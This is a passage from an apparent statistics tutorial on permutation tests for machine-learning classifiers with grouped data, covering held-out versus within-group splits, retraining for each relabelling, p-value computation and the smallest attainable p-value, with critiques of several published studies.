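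The phone recordings from the mPower study partly supported each side. With people held out, the voice classifier again showed no sign of recognising Parkinson's disease. For the tapping task with 22 men, the p-value was 0.014 with the within-group split and 0.055 with people held out. Across 30 different splits, the held-out p-values varied much more than the within-group ones. Chaibub Neto and colleagues accepted that there was probably some underfitting, since only half of the 22 men were available for training. With 290 people, the held-out p-values were much lower.

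In the autism study, accuracy on held-out children also depended on the number of children in the training set. It was at chance with 4 or 10 children, 61% with 20, and 75% with 39. The within-group classifier was already perfect with four. Holding groups out can therefore lead to underfitting, though having more groups reduces it. This makes a low held-out score from ten patients weak evidence that the cue is absent, but it does not make the within-group score a better guide to performance on new patients.

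Little also pointed out that holding out groups, such as people, does not expose label-aligned shortcuts. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the sick ones, a classifier can use signs of age, which also predict the label in new people from the same study. The permutation test does not catch these shortcuts either.

### Leaving out one group at a time

When there are few groups, researchers often hold out one group for testing, train on the others, and repeat until each group has been held out once. This keeps the training set as large as possible, but it can push accuracy well below 50% when there is nothing to learn.

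Suppose there are five sick and five healthy patients. Holding out a sick patient leaves four sick and five healthy patients for training, while holding out a healthy patient leaves five sick and four healthy. The held-out patient's class is therefore always the minority in training. A classifier that finds no useful pattern tends to predict the more common class in its training set. If it did so for all ten patients, its accuracy would be 0%.

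Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, worked out the size of the effect. If N examples have labels 0 or 1 with average μ, then removing an example with label *y* leaves a training set with the average

(μN − *y*) / (N − 1).

For our ten patients, this is 4/9 when the held-out patient is sick (*y* = 1) and 5/9 when the patient is healthy (*y* = 0). The difference is always 1/(N − 1), so it shrinks as the number of groups grows. The number of images per group doesn't affect it if every group supplies the same number.

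Austin and colleagues found that logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, had an average AUC of 0.23 on random data, where the average should be 0.5. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method averaged 0.48, because their predictions were pulled less towards the overall average. A neural network could score anywhere in this range, depending on how readily it defaults to the more common class. The researchers also built a useless predictor that always favoured whichever class was rarer in the training set, and it had a perfect AUC of 1.

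The simplest remedy is to hold out one group from each class at a time. With five groups in each class, there are 25 such pairs, and each leaves four groups per class for training. Alternatively, we can hold out one group and drop a random group of the opposite class from the training set. Austin and colleagues recommend this second method when holding out single examples, because it also works with unequal classes. On 49 public datasets, it raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81.

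The bias does not invalidate the permutation test. Every relabelling of the ten patients also has five in each class, so the relabelled runs are biased in the same way as the run with the true labels. But the null distribution may then centre on, say, 35%, and an observed accuracy of 50% could be a good result. Comparing it with the theoretical chance level of 50% would make it look no better than guessing.

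When we hold out several groups at once, choosing them to suit the true labels can give those labels an advantage that has nothing to do with the images. Suppose we hold out four of the ten patients, two sick and two healthy. If we keep this split and permute the labels, only 120 of the 252 possible labellings still have two of each class in the test set, and in 12 of the 252, all four test patients have the same label. To avoid this problem, we can choose the held-out groups afresh for each relabelling by the same rule, or choose them at random without looking at the labels. A within-group split can stay fixed, because it takes the same share of images from every group whatever the labels are.

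### What the within-group test adds

A group-held-out split estimates how well a classifier will do on new patients, which a within-group test cannot do. If there are enough groups to hold some out, the held-out accuracy should be the main result. Chaibub Neto and colleagues give the same advice and present their within-group test mainly as a tool for examining classifiers already evaluated with the wrong split. A reviewer with the data can use the test to find out how much of a reported 98% accuracy could come from recognising patients.

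When there are few groups, the within-group test can also pick up a cue that a held-out test misses, because it trains on images of every group. A held-out test with ten patients may train on only five or six, which can be too few for the classifier to learn the cue. This may have happened with the tapping data. In the autism data, the within-group test missed a cue that the held-out test picked up, because recognising the children already gave a perfect score. The within-group test is probably most useful when there are few groups and the shortcut alone scores clearly below 100%, but neural networks trained on images often score close to 100% from the shortcut alone.

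A single split also requires less training than leaving out one group at a time, because each relabelling needs one round of training instead of one per group. With ten patients, each treated as a group, training on all 252 labellings takes 252 rounds instead of 2,520.

A permutation test is still needed when whole groups are held out, because a good held-out score can be luck. If a classifier guesses one answer for each of ten patients by tossing a coin, it gets at least seven right about 17% of the time. Hundreds of images per patient do not help if the classifier tends to give all images of a patient the same answer. Permuting the labels between groups and repeating the whole held-out procedure accounts for this.

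*Leakage-Safe Machine Learning for Hydrogen Embrittlement Detection in 316L Stainless Steel* (Awais, Yaseen and colleagues, September 2026) combines the two methods. Hydrogen can seep into steel and make it brittle, and the researchers looked for visible traces of hydrogen in electron microscope images. They had 31 images from 14 regions of steel, eight untreated and six charged with hydrogen. They held out one region at a time and trained on the other 13. Some regions had only one image, so a within-group split of all 14 was impossible.

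The best of their six methods combined a simple measure of surface texture with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that suits small datasets. It classified 16 of the 18 untreated images and 9 of the 13 hydrogen-charged ones correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 0.79. A small neural network reached 0.67. The researchers drew 500 of the 3,003 possible ways to label six of the 14 regions as hydrogen-charged, and repeated the whole procedure for each. Three did as well as the true labels, which gives a p-value of 0.008 if we include the true labelling in the count. When they added a second set of texture measures, balanced accuracy fell to 0.62 and the p-value rose to 0.174.

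The p-value of 0.008 is too low, because Awais and colleagues tested the method that had already scored best of six on the same images. The relabelled runs used only that method, so their scores were not the best of six. A fair comparison would run all six methods on every relabelling and keep the best score each time. A rough, cautious correction is to multiply the p-value by six, which gives 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

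The choice of group is a more serious concern, because Awais and colleagues permuted labels between regions but do not say how many separate pieces of steel the regions came from. If all six hydrogen-charged regions lay on one piece, they would share the same polishing, handling and perhaps microscope session. Holding out one region would leave five others from the same piece in the training set, so the classifier could recognise the piece instead of the effect of hydrogen. The piece of steel would then be the right unit to hold out and permute, and the study might contain too few pieces for a permutation test.

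## Retraining the classifier for each relabelling

After choosing the groups and the split, we run the rest of the test as a loop. The safest way to program it is to put every step from reading the labels to computing the accuracy into one function, called `run` below. We call it once with the true labels and once with each relabelling.

```
run(labels, seed):
    give every image its group's label (training, validation and test)
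    compute class weights and choose training settings from these labels
    train a new network from its starting weights
    return its accuracy on the test images, scored with these labels

observed accuracy = run(true labels, new seed)

repeat M times:
    relabelling = true labels shuffled between groups
    add run(relabelling, new seed) to the null accuracy distribution
```

The validation images are a third set, which developers use to choose settings during training. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training. No trained network carries over from one call to the next.

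The algorithm by Chaibub Neto and colleagues also shuffles the labels before dividing them between training and test sets. For cross-validation, *MVPA permutation schemes* distinguishes relabelling the whole dataset beforehand from relabelling each fold separately. The group-level test needs the whole dataset relabelled beforehand, so that each group keeps the same label throughout.

### Why shuffling the labels after training is not enough

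Training once, keeping the network's predictions and shuffling only the test labels would take much less computation. Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*. They recorded the magnetic fields of one man's brain while he silently repeated digits shown on a screen, and trained a network to identify which of the ten digits he was repeating. The network was right on 22.6% of 1,000 test trials. They then shuffled the test labels 100,000 times and compared each shuffle with the original predictions. The median accuracy across shuffles was 10.0% and none reached 22.6%, giving a p-value of about 0.00001.

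This is good evidence that the network's answers are more accurate than guessing, which is what Kwon and colleagues wanted to know. But the same method cannot detect a label-independent shortcut.

The network that sorts the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 is 98.5% accurate, and we assume it makes equally many errors on each digit. We keep its answers and permute the labels between the ten digits. If a relabelling moves one digit out of each class, the network's answers become wrong for two of the ten digits, and accuracy falls to about 79%. There are 25 such relabellings. Another 100 move two digits out of each class and give about 60%, and the remaining 126 give less than 50%. Only the true labelling gives 98.5%, so the p-value is 1/252, or 0.004. Any network with near-perfect accuracy would get this result, whatever it had learned. When Wadduwage and colleagues retrained the network for each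 labelling, it did at least as well on about nine in ten labellings as on the true one.

The network learned the true label of each digit during training, so its answers fit those labels best. To find out whether it could have learned other labels equally well, we have to train it on them.

*MVPANI*, a toolkit for analysing brain scans, retrains the classifier on shuffled labels but tests it on the true ones. Like the test by Kong and Li, changing only the training labels cannot reveal the shortcut. In the digit example, the p-value would again be 1/252, even if we shuffled by group.

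The R package described in *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022) offers two versions of the permutation test. One refits the classifier on shuffled labels. The other takes less computation because it compares shuffled labels with the original ones without using a classifier, but it only shows how well random guessing would do.

According to *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016), a permutation loop that contains only the evaluation tests one particular classifier, while a loop that also contains the training tests whether any classifier can be learned that beats chance. In the simulations of *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (2021), repeating the entire cross-validation on each permuted dataset was the only statistically valid strategy.

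### Steps that use the labels

Retraining the network is not enough if other steps still depend on the true labels. Such steps usually put the relabelled runs at a disadvantage, which lowers the null distribution and makes the p-value too small.

| Step | What goes wrong if we do it once with the true labels |
|---|---|
| Class weights, which make errors on the smaller class count for more | If groups differ in size, a relabelling can make the smaller class the larger one. The old weights then favour the wrong class, and accuracy falls. |
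| Stratified split, which gives each class the same share of the training and test sets | The relabelled classes are unevenly divided between the two sets. This can shift the null distribution and change its spread. |
| Tuning, such as the choice of learning rate | The relabelled runs use settings that suited a different task, so their accuracy tends to be too low. |
| Early stopping, which ends training when validation accuracy no longer improves | If the true labels took four passes through the images and a relabelling needs eight, stopping after four leaves that run half-trained. |
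| Choice of checkpoint, the saved copy of the network that does best on the validation images | If the validation images keep their true labels, this step picks the copy that has learned the new labels least. |

If training uses early stopping, we apply the same stopping rule in every run and let the number of passes through the training data vary. We can instead fix one number of passes for all runs before seeing any results, as Wadduwage and colleagues did with five. With a fixed number, the test result also depends on how quickly the network learns each labelling.

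Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured the effect of leaving tuning out of the permutation loop. He simulated data from 40 people with no difference between the two classes, then selected one of several candidate classifiers. With eight candidates, permuting the labels only after the selection gave a false positive in 24% of the simulated datasets, compared with 4% when he repeated the selection for every relabelling. With four candidates, the rates were 10% and 3%. These rates are rough, since each comes from only 25 to 30 datasets, but the cause is the same as in the hydrogen study, where the relabelled runs used only the best of six methods. Repeating the selection raised the 95th percentile of the null distribution from an AUC of 0.667 to 0.719.

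Alve also found a mistake of this kind in his own work, which used wrist movements to tell 23 people with depression from 32 without. He kept each person's data in a single fold and gave each fold a similar share of patients. At first he reused these folds for every relabelling, and the null distribution averaged 0.471 instead of 0.5. When he drew new folds to suit each relabelling, the average rose to 0.499. He concludes that the reused folds exaggerated significance, but that may not hold for very high scores, because the best relabelled run scored 0.821 with the old folds and only 0.709 with the new ones. The observed AUC of 0.928 was above both.

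According to *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016), redrawing the folds after each permutation is standard practice in neuroimaging. Keeping the same folds is also valid if researchers drew them without looking at the outcome. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) describes a test that used fixed folds and repeated the tuning for each of 200 permutations.

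Feature selection should also be repeated for each relabelling. Yüksel Dal, Kilic and Gamgam (2026), in *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline*, ranked 400 brain regions by how well each one separated two stages of cognitive decline, and trained a classifier on the best five. They repeated both the ranking and the training for each of 1,000 shuffles. If they had kept the original five regions, the classifiers trained on shuffled labels would have used features chosen with the original labels.

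Steps that don't use the labels can be run once, before the labels are permuted. In their main tests, Kong and Li standardised their measurements once for all permutations, because standardising uses no labels. In a test where they also tuned the classifier, they repeated the tuning for every permutation. Cropping images or adjusting their brightness can also be done once if the program processes all images the same way.

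The same rule applies to a pretrained encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers for a small classifier to use. We can reuse an encoder for every relabelling only if it was not trained on the true labels of these groups. Suppose we trained it to separate sick from healthy patients. It may have learned to give all sick patients similar numbers, in which case a new classifier could not tell patient 2 from patient 3. The relabelled runs would score badly, and the test would fail to detect that the encoder had reached its accuracy by recognising patients.

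An encoder trained on other images, or on these images without labels, does not have this problem. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) used a pretrained encoder for EEG recordings and refitted only a small classifier for each of 100 relabellings by participant. The classifier scored 0.836 at telling people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, and averaged 0.503 after relabelling. None of the relabelled runs did as well as the original, which gives a p-value of 0.0099. The test is valid as long as the encoder's training did not use these participants' diagnoses.

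Decisions that people make are harder to repeat for each relabelling. Researchers may have spent months trying network designs and kept the one that did best with the true labels, and no program can repeat that search. Alve points out that the test cannot correct for such choices, and that the only remedies are to register the analysis in advance or to use a new set of participants.

### Seeds and repeated runs

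A neural network starts with random weights and processes the training images in random order, so two runs with the same labels give slightly different accuracies. When Kwon and colleagues trained their network with ten different seeds, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

Alve gives a short proof that the test controls false positives even if the analysis is random, as long as we handle the randomness the same way for the true labels and every relabelling. We can meet this condition by drawing a new seed for each run or by using one fixed seed for all of them.

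Training ten times with the true labels, keeping the best run and comparing it with single relabelled runs produces too many false positives. If the labels make no difference and runs vary only by chance, the best of the ten lands in the top 5% of the null distribution with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Comparing the average of the ten runs with single relabelled runs makes the test too strict, because the average varies less than a single run and so rarely reaches the top of the distribution.

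A fixed seed makes the result reproducible, but another seed might give a different p-value. Wadduwage and colleagues fixed their seeds and also repeated their experiments on planted cues five times. In one, the cue was faint, a rotation of about 5 degrees applied to the digits 0 to 4. Accuracy averaged 99.2% across the five repetitions and hardly varied, but the p-value averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.48. Since a p-value lies between 0 and 1, some repetitions must have given a value near 0 and others a value near 1. Training noise is probably not the only cause, because each digit's exact rotation angle was also random. Their transformer, a different type of network, gave unstable p-values at most angles.

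When nearly all labellings score between 98% and 100%, a difference of a few tenths of a point can decide the rank of the true one. Training several times with every labelling, true or permuted, and ranking the averages helps in this case. The permutation test is still valid, because the average of, say, five runs is another way to score a labelling. Five runs per labelling take five times as much computation, and the smallest attainable p-value stays the same because the number of labellings has not changed.

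### Comparing twenty runs with twenty by t-test

Repeated runs can also mislead if we count them as separate evidence. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A novel classification framework for genome-wide association study of whole brain MRI*, looked for genetic variants with visible effects in brain scans. For each of 313,267 variants, they labelled the images by the version each person carried and trained a network to tell the two classes apart. They repeated this for slices in three directions and took the 500 variants with the highest test scores in each direction, for a total of 1,321 distinct variants.

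For these, they retrained the network 20 times with the true labels and 20 times with shuffled labels, then compared the two sets of scores with a t-test, which tests whether two averages differ by more than the variation within each set would explain. The smallest p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

The 20 runs with the true labels all used the same split. They show precisely how well the network does with that one labelling. We want to know whether the true labelling is unusual among all possible ones, which we can't learn from more runs with the same labels.

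Suppose there is no cue, but some labellings are slightly easier to learn than others. Their average accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each run also has training noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. A labelling half a point easier than average is quite ordinary, since about 31% of labellings are easier still.

We now train *n* times with this labelling and once with each of *n* random relabellings. The first set of scores varies only through training noise, so its variance is 1. The second set also varies between labellings, so its variance is 2. The expected t-statistic is roughly

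0.5 / √((1 + 2) / *n*) ≈ 0.29 √*n*,

which grows without limit as we add runs.

| Runs in each set | Typical p-value for this ordinary labelling | Share of all labellings with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | about 27% |
| 100 | 0.002 | about 39% |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻¹⁸ | about 46% |

The last column should be 5%, since none of these labellings has a cue behind it. With enough runs it approaches 50%, because half of all labellings are easier than average and the t-test eventually detects even the smallest advantage. If we instead rank this labelling's average among the averages for the others, its p-value stays near 0.31 however many runs we do.

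Two other choices probably made the p-values in the genome study smaller still. Yu and colleagues picked the variants by their scores on the test set, then retrained and retested on the same split. Among 313,267 labellings, some will fit the people in the test set by luck, and those will fit again after retraining. They also shuffled the labels image by image, although most participants had several scans. They kept all of a person's images on one side of the split, so recognising people could not raise the scores. But a network tends to give all scans of one person the same answer, so when those scans also share a label, as they do for a genetic variant, it tends to get them all right or all wrong together. Scores for such labellings therefore vary more than scores for image-level shuffles, and the shuffled runs understate how far an arbitrary variant's score can be from zero.

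Some of the variants may still be real findings, since earlier studies had linked 11 of the top 20 to brain measurements. To test one properly, we would shuffle its labels between people, do the same number of runs for each shuffle, and rank the true labelling's average among the shuffled averages. We would also need new test participants or a repeat of the whole search for every shuffle. The search took over 900,000 networks at about 20 seconds each, or more than 200 days of computing on a single graphics card, so new participants are the realistic option.

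### Computing cost and pretraining

The number of training rounds is the number of labellings multiplied by the runs per labelling and the number of folds. With 999 relabellings plus the true labels, five runs each and a single split, that makes 5,000 rounds. These take about 28 hours if the network trains in 20 seconds, and about seven months if it trains in an hour. The rounds are independent, so we can spread them over as many machines as we have.

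Retraining simple classifiers takes negligible compute. Chaibub Neto and colleagues used 10,000 relabellings with random forests. They also devised a second test, for whether a classifier recognises people at all. It compares the median of the null distribution with medians from data in which they shuffled the measurements between recordings. That took 1,000 shuffles with 300 relabellings each, or 300,000 training rounds.

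The simplest way to save time is to try only a random sample of the relabellings. One of the bacterial experiments by Wadduwage and colleagues had 6,435 possible labellings. The p-value settled after about 1,000 of them, which cut the time needed by about 84%, though a p-value from a sample always has some sampling error.

Wadduwage and colleagues also tried pretraining with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of its input. They computed the encoder's output once and trained only a small classifier for each relabelling.

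| | Time for encoding | Time for relabelled runs | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images, no pretraining | none | 651 min 55 s | 79.88% | 0.6059 |
| Microscope images, pretraining | 12 min | 11 min 27 s | 72.00% | 0.3120 |
| Light spectra, no pretraining | none | 36 min 23 s | 80.14% | 0.0160 |
| Light spectra, pretraining | 38 s | 22 min 43 s | 73.67% | 0.0100 |

For the microscope images, which the network sorted by antibiotic resistance, the relabelled runs took 11 minutes instead of nearly 11 hours. The whole evaluation, including 12 minutes for encoding, was about 28 times faster. For the spectra, which the network sorted by antibiotic group, pretraining cut the time by a little under 40%.

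Wadduwage and colleagues conclude that pretraining saves time without making the test less reliable. The test is valid with or without pretraining, but it tests a different classifier in each case. Pretraining lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points on the images and by more than 6 on the spectra. On the images, it also roughly halved the p-value, from 0.6059 to 0.3120. A fixed encoder limits the classifier's ability to pick up both signs of resistance and the identity of an isolate, and it may limit one more than the other.

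The change did not affect the verdict in either experiment, because both p-values for the images are far above 0.05 and both for the spectra are below it. It could affect the verdict if the result were closer to the threshold. A p-value from the fast version therefore applies only to the accuracy of 72.00%, and a researcher who wants to defend the 79.88% has to run the slow version.

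## Computing and reading the p-value

If we have trained the classifier on every possible relabelling, the p-value is a simple fraction:

p = (number of relabellings whose accuracy is at least the observed accuracy) / M

M is the number of relabellings, including the true labelling. The true labelling always counts towards the numerator, so p cannot be lower than 1/M. We use the original run for the true labelling instead of retraining, because a second run could score slightly lower and the numerator could then be zero.

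Relabellings that tie with the true labels count towards the p-value. If 40 of 252 relabellings, including the true one, reach 100% accuracy, the p-value is 40/252, or about 0.16, even though none beats the true labels. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, point out that ties can make the test conservative, meaning that it gives false positives less often than the threshold allows. They describe a version that breaks ties at random and has exactly the right false positive rate, but two researchers with identical runs could then report different p-values. If a classifier often scores 100%, it is probably better to replace accuracy with a finer measure, such as one that also reflects how confident the network was in each answer, but we have to choose that measure before seeing the results.

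### Why a sampled p-value should not be zero

Eleven patients and eleven healthy people allow 705,432 relabellings, which is usually too many. We then draw *m* relabellings at random, count the number *b* that match or beat the observed accuracy, and compute

p = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

The added 1 counts the true labelling. Suppose there is no cue and we draw 19 relabellings. Each of the 20 labellings, including the true one, is equally likely to score best, so the true labelling comes first, with *b* = 0, one time in 20. The formula gives this probability, 1/20 or 0.05. The simpler fraction *b*/*m* would give zero, as if the result were impossible without a cue.

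Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show how much damage this can do in genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes at once. With 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, *b*/*m* is zero for about 30 genes even if no gene has any effect. The usual corrections for multiple testing multiply each p-value by some number, so these p-values stay at zero.

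The error is smaller in a single test. If we call a result significant whenever *b*/*m* is 0.05 or less, the false positive rate is 9.5% with 20 relabellings, 5.9% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000. The corrected formula keeps it below 5% in all three cases. Chaibub Neto and colleagues used *b*/*m* and reported several p-values of 0. They used 10,000 relabellings, so these should be 1/10,001, or about 0.0001.

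According to Hemerik and Goeman, the corrected formula is valid if we draw with replacement from all relabellings, including the true one, or without replacement from all the others. If we instead draw with replacement from only the others, the p-value can be far too small in small studies. For example, if two groups have one label and three have the other, there are only nine relabellings besides the true one. If we draw 999 times from those nine and the true labels beat every draw, the formula gives 0.001, although the true labelling only ranks first out of ten.

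Phipson and Smyth recommend drawing without replacement, which gives more statistical power (the chance of a small p-value when there is a real effect) for the same number of runs. With replacement, the formula also gives p-values that are slightly too large when there are few distinct relabellings. For 252 distinct relabellings, 100 draws and *b* = 0, it gives 0.0099, while the exact p-value is 0.0080.

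### Sampling error

Another random draw of relabellings would give a slightly different p-value. If *p* is the value we would get from all possible relabellings, the standard error of the value estimated from *m* random relabellings is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*).

| p from all relabellings | *m* = 100 | *m* = 1,000 | *m* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
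| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

With 1,000 relabellings, the estimate of a true p-value of 0.05 will usually fall between 0.036 and 0.064. About 1,500 relabellings are needed for an estimate of 0.04 to be two standard errors below 0.05. If the p-value is near 0.5, 100 relabellings are enough to show that the result is not significant.

Sampling error makes borderline results hard to reproduce, but it does not add false positives, because the corrected formula accounts for it. Phipson and Smyth write that the only drawback of a small *m* is lower power. A small *m* also limits how low the p-value can go. *Integrating Biosynthetic, Genomic and Ecological Open Data for Medicinal Plant Research* (2026) describes a test of a classifier's balanced accuracy with 200 label permutations, which cannot give a p-value below 1/201, or about 0.005.

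### The smallest attainable p-value

If a study has too few groups, extra draws do not help. With *n*₁ groups in one class and *n*₂ in the other, the number of relabellings is

M = (*n*₁ + *n*₂)! / (*n*₁! × *n*₂!).

The labels of five patients and five healthy people can be assigned in 252 ways, and the smallest p-value is in practice 2/252, or about 0.008. Every labelling has a mirror image that swaps "patient" and "healthy", which leaves 126 distinct divisions. The network has to separate the same two sets of images under both labellings, so it reaches the same accuracy apart from training noise. Even with a perfect cue, the true labelling therefore ties with its mirror image.

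The lady tasting tea does not have this problem because her answers are fixed. Swapping the names of the two kinds of cup turns eight right answers into eight wrong ones, so her p-value can be as low as 1/70. A network retrained after the swap learns the new names and can score as well as before.

The effect appears in Wadduwage and colleagues' results for digits and clothing. They give 0.004 as the smallest attainable p-value, but of their 36 p-values, 12 are 0.008 and only 5 are 0.004. A value of 0.004 means that the mirror image happened to score slightly lower than the true labelling.

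Classes of unequal size have no mirror images, because exchanging the names would change the number of groups in each class.

| Groups in each class | Relabellings | Distinct divisions | Smallest p-value in practice | Can it reach 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 10 | 0.100 | No |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 10 | 0.100 | No |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 35 | 0.029 | Yes |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 126 | 0.008 | Yes |
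| 6 and 6 | 924 | 462 | 0.002 | Yes |

With three groups against three, a p-value of 1/20, or exactly 0.05, can occur if training noise happens to favour the true labelling over its mirror image. One of the bacterial tests by Wadduwage and colleagues had two groups against three, so it could not have given a significant result, however clear the cue.

Adding images to the existing groups doesn't change the smallest possible p-value. Adding a group usually lowers it, but not when the classes go from three and four groups to four each, because there are 35 divisions in both cases.

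When the two classes are the same size, we can halve the work by training on only one relabelling from each pair that differs only in having the class names swapped. *Flow Orchestrated Regulatory Genomics Engine (FORGE)* (2026), which describes software for genetic data, counts this way and finds 462 distinct divisions of twelve animals into two groups of six. It draws 50 of them, excluding the true one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Running all 462 would lower that to about 0.002.

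Matched designs need more groups to reach a small p-value, because we can only exchange labels within pairs. Five patients with matched healthy partners give 2⁵ = 32 relabellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.063. If the same ten people were unmatched, it would be 0.008. At least six pairs are needed to reach 0.05. *Cross-Scale Convergence in Epigenetic Gene Regulation* (2026) gives a similar warning about cancer studies, where researchers often compare a tumour with normal tissue from the same patient.

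### Near-copies of the true labelling

Some relabellings differ very little from the true one. With five patients and five healthy people, the 252 relabellings break down as follows:

| Patients who keep the label "patient" | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of relabellings | 1 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 1 |

There are 25 ways to swap the labels of one of the five patients and one of the five healthy people. Reversing every label in each of these gives 25 more, in which only one patient keeps the correct label. These 50 relabellings divide the ten people almost as the true labels do, with one person from each class in the wrong group.

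Near-copies do little harm if the network uses only the cue. Suppose it detects the disease perfectly but cannot tell individuals apart, so it scores 100% with the true labels. On the 50 near-copies, where two of the ten people have the wrong label for their condition, it scores about 80%. It scores about 60% on the other 200 relabelings, so the p-value is still 0.008.

Near-copies reduce the power of the test when the network can also recognise people. The network can then learn the disease and memorise the two exceptions, so it may score as high on a near-copy as on the true labels. If it does so on all 50, the p-value is at least 52/252, or 0.21, however clear the cue is. For a p-value below 0.05, at most 12 of the 252 relabellings can reach the observed accuracy, including the true labelling and its mirror image.

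In genetics, *Robust multi-group gene set analysis with few replicates* describes the same problem as true biological signal "leaking" into the null distribution. Koning and Hemerik (2022), in *More Efficient Exact Group-Invariance Testing*, analysed its effect on simpler statistics, such as the difference between the averages of two classes. Swapping one person from each class of five leaves 60% of the true difference. They proved that the more signal the relabellings retain, the stronger the signal has to be for the test to detect it reliably.

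The near-copies should be kept, although the balanced shuffle by Jamalabadi and colleagues excludes them by using only relabellings that split each true class evenly. Hemerik and Goeman warn that balanced permutations can produce too many false positives. For example, the patients in a small study may happen to look alike for reasons unrelated to the disease. Some unrestricted relabellings keep most of them together, but balanced ones always split them up, which makes the true labels look more exceptional than they are.

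A restricted set of permutations is safe if it is closed, meaning that undoing any permutation in it, or applying any two in succession, gives a permutation that is also in the set. Koning and Hemerik looked for closed sets with little leakage. In their simulations, such a set needed about half as many permutations as a random sample to reach the same power. They concluded that no closed subset can be more powerful than the full set.

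Koning (2023), in *More Power by Using Fewer Permutations*, found that smaller sets of permutations can give more power when researchers test many hypotheses at once. In one simulation with 1,000 hypotheses and 32 observations, sets of 16 to 64 transformations had substantially more power than much larger ones. For a single hypothesis and normally distributed data, he proved that a larger closed set is always at least as powerful as a smaller one inside it. The proof doesn't cover a neural network's accuracy, but with only 126 divisions to run, there is little reason to leave any out.

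Using more groups is a more reliable remedy. With six groups in each class, the true labelling, its near-copies and all their mirror images make up 8% of the relabellings. With seven, they make up 100 of 3,432, or 2.9%, so the p-value can fall below 0.05 even if every near-copy scores as high as the true labelling. Relabellings that exchange two people from each class may also score highly, so seven groups per class may not be enough.

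### Reading the p-value with the null distribution

The p-value only ranks the true labelling among the others. The position of the null distribution shows roughly how accurate the classifier can be without the cue. For a within-group split, there are four cases:

| | Observed accuracy inside the null distribution | Observed accuracy above the null distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Null near chance** | The classifier has found neither the cue nor the group shortcut. | The classifier uses something that goes with the true labels, and recognising groups adds little. |
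| **Null well above chance** | Recognising groups is enough to explain the accuracy, though a cue may still be present. | The classifier gains something from a feature that goes with the true labels, but could score well without it. |

Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated all four, measuring performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. When the simulated people did not differ, the observed AUC lay inside a null distribution centred near 0.5. When people differed only in how variable their recordings were, the null distribution was above 0.5, and the p-value was 0.31. When a disease effect was added to recordings that already identified people, the null distribution was also above 0.5, and the observed AUC lay above it.

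In the remaining simulation, the disease was the only difference between people. The observed AUC was far above the null distribution, but the null median was 0.55 rather than 0.5, because most relabellings leave more sick people in one class than in the other. A null distribution slightly above chance is therefore weak evidence that the classifier recognises groups. The effect is larger with five groups per class. The network described above, which detects the disease perfectly but cannot tell people apart, averages 64% over the 252 relabellings.

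The mPower phone recordings from 22 men, 11 with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, give two of the four cases in real data. The voice classifier had an AUC of 0.952, against a null median of 0.954. The p-value was 0.58, so more than half of the sampled divisions of the men were at least as easy to learn as the division into sick and healthy. Chaibub Neto and colleagues repeated the analysis with 30 different splits of the recordings, and none gave a p-value below 0.05.

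The tapping classifier's observed AUC was high relative to its null distribution (p = 0.014), even though that distribution was itself well above chance. Age is unlikely to explain why the classifier did better with the true labels, because the researchers had matched the two classes by age.

The wider the null distribution, the further the observed AUC has to be above the median to give the same p-value. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also tested two public sets of voice recordings, one with just 195 recordings from 32 people. The null distributions were again above 0.5 but much wider, which they attribute to the small test sets.

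### Reporting the result

We recommend publishing a histogram of the accuracies from the relabelled data, with the observed accuracy marked on it, and reporting the p-value next to the smallest one the design allows. With three groups against three, 0.1 is the smallest possible p-value, whereas with six against six it means that about 92 of the 924 relabellings reached at least the observed accuracy.

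The histogram can show patterns that are not visible from the p-value alone. In *High-dimensional randomization-based inference capitalizing on classical design and modern computing*, about 84% of the possible assignments in the randomised experiment gave a test statistic of exactly zero. With image classifiers, a similar concentration at 100% would show that many relabellings had reached the maximum score.

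The gap between the observed accuracy and the null median is also worth reporting. Chaibub Neto and colleagues prefer the median to the mean because the null distribution can be lopsided. Suppose two classifiers each score 99% on ten groups, with a p-value of 0.008. If the null median is 98.5% for the first and 60% for the second, the gaps are 0.5 and 39 percentage points. Recognising groups could account for nearly all of the first classifier's accuracy but for much less of the second's.

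The gap does not measure how much the classifier uses the cue. If recognising groups alone gives 98.5% accuracy, the gap cannot exceed 1.5 points, even if the classifier trained on the true labels relies entirely on the cue and ignores the groups. The relabelled runs show what the network can learn when the labels no longer follow the cue, which may differ from what it learned with the true labels.

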